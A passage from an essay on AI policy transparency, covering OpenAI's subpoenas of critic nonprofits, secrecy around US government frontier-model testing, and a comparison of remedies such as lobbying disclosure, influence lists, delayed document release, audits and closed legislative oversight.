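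OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest (*OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, The Decoder). Kwon said Encode had supported Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit.

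It is fair to ask who funds a group that wants to change the law. But OpenAI asked for much more than that:

- From Encode it wanted all documents and messages about SB 53, which had little obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit.
- From the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, it wanted the date and amount of every donation. It also wanted every document about OpenAI's governance, including confidential conversations with the company's former staff.
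- From another group it reportedly wanted messages about two other California bills.

These details come from *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant, and that small groups would face large legal bills whether they complied or fought. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said insurers then refused to cover the group, at least one because of the dispute. Months before it was subpoenaed, the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk.

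A judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company also had doubts, saying in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. Later that month, a magistrate judge blocked further discovery about the $97.4 billion offer, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI hadn't responded. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great."

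None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. But a company's demands can frighten people who talk to its critics, even if it doesn't intend them to. The US Supreme Court recognised this danger in 1958, when it ruled that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP, a civil rights group, to reveal its members' names.

If the same standard applied to both sides, OpenAI and Encode would each disclose who pays for its policy work and what it asked California to change. Neither would have to tell an opponent which journalists, legislators or former employees it had spoken to.

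### Governments that test models in private

Under OpenAI's proposal for SB 53, a company could have met California's public duties by signing a federal agreement whose terms might be secret. Much about the federal agreements is not public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new ones to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's testing centre, successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Some covered unreleased models, and companies often removed or weakened their models' safeguards for the tests, according to Executive Gov. The government said it would test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it didn't disclose the details of the agreements or what it would do about a dangerous result (*US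 to evaluate upcoming models*).

The framework that followed Trump's June order is also secret. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) said in August that the framework could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though many details were confidential. In early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the freedom of information law. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports allegations that the secrecy could hide corruption. The government soon released 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy that month, according to The Information's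 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had gained influence over the testing centre as well. The centre is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes.

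An informal reporting line is also a form of quiet influence. If the White House wanted the centre to go easy on a friendly company or hard on an unfriendly one, a phone call might be enough. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't distinguish honest testing from favouritism, and honest officials can't show that they tested fairly.

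The government has good reason to hide its test questions, any weaknesses it finds, and how to remove a model's safeguards. It has much less reason to hide the rest, and could publish the framework's rules, the number of models tested, how often the centre objected to a release, and who can overrule the centre.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy suits every kind of quiet work. Each reveals something different, and people can evade all of them.

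| Remedy | What it reveals | Cost in trust | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing funders and requests | Who paid, and what they wanted | Donors to unpopular groups may face reprisals | Send money through an intermediary, or describe requests vaguely |
| Listing who influenced a text | Whose advice reached the people drafting it | Officials may avoid unpopular advisers | Leave out informal calls, or bury one important name among hundreds |
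| Releasing documents later | What people actually wrote or said | People may speak less freely | Phone instead of writing, or keep extending the delay |
| Confidential outside audit | An independent verdict on private records | Small, if nothing leaks | Choose a friendly auditor, or withhold records |
| Closed legislative oversight | Secrets, but only to a few elected members | Members may leak them or use them for party advantage | Brief members late, or tell them too little |

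A government can require lobbyists to disclose their requests, as Ireland has since 2015. Lobbyists there must report three times a year which officials they contacted, about what, and what result they wanted. Under these rules, a nonprofit that asked the ministry for a fifteen-day deadline for incident reports would have to disclose that request, but could keep its memo private.

Disclosing donors' names is riskier, even when only the government is supposed to see them. California used to require charities to give the state their major donors' names in confidence, and the state accidentally put almost 2,000 of these lists online. The US Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2021. A reasonable compromise would require disclosure only of donors who provide a large share of a group's policy budget, since a donor who gives $50 can hardly control the group's advice.

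An influence list makes officials responsible for disclosure instead of lobbyists. Since late 2023, the European Parliament has required the member in charge of a report to list the people and organisations who gave input on it. Since 2024, the German government has had to disclose when lobbyists contribute substantially to one of its bills. If the Parliament's rule had been in force when it approved its version of the AI Act in June 2023, the list should have shown whether OpenAI had made its case to the members in charge. But those members compile the lists themselves and don't have to explain what each organisation asked for, so a list works best alongside disclosures like Ireland's.

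Delayed release preserves more detail but changes how people talk. The US Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after members knew transcripts would be released, and found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly afterwards but became more reluctant to challenge their colleagues. Five years would be too long for most AI policy, since Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. Releasing memos a year after a decision would usually let critics respond while the policy still mattered. Diplomatic talks may need longer.

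*A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* proposes something similar for political donations, after its author gave $7,000 to the campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had passed an AI safety bill. Watchdogs would investigate candidates privately while fundraisers need secrecy, then publish their findings so others could check the watchdogs' judgement. The author wants the watchdogs to be separate from the fundraisers and to work as individuals, because staff of one organisation feel pressure to protect each other's reputations. The same idea could work for private policy advice, especially if the watchdogs sealed their forecasts beforehand. The author admits that powerful people might retaliate or sue for libel, and hasn't found a complete answer to that.

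Outside auditors already examine how some technology companies handle government demands for user data or censorship. Companies such as Google and Microsoft belong to the Global Network Initiative, which has independent assessors review their confidential records and publishes a summary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left the initiative in 2013, after leaks about American surveillance showed how much the law stopped companies from revealing, even to fellow members. An auditor of quiet policy work should therefore say publicly which kinds of records it couldn't see. This kind of audit suits claims such as the Center for AI Policy's claim of three secret bill edits.

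For classified work, closed legislative oversight may be the only realistic choice. Committees in both chambers of Congress have supervised the intelligence agencies in secret since the 1970s. They already oversee the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which AI models Trump's order covers, so they could ask to see the testing framework without a new law. But members can't always act on what they learn. In March 2013, the director of national intelligence publicly told Senator Ron Wyden that the NSA didn't knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents that June.

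Most of these remedies would not cover a phone call like the one Sacks made to Trump in May 2026, since it might not count as lobbying or leave any document. An influence list is the most likely to reveal such a call, because the White House would have to provide the list, and several people there knew about the call. The White House could still leave Sacks off, but that would be a specific false statement that any of those people could expose.
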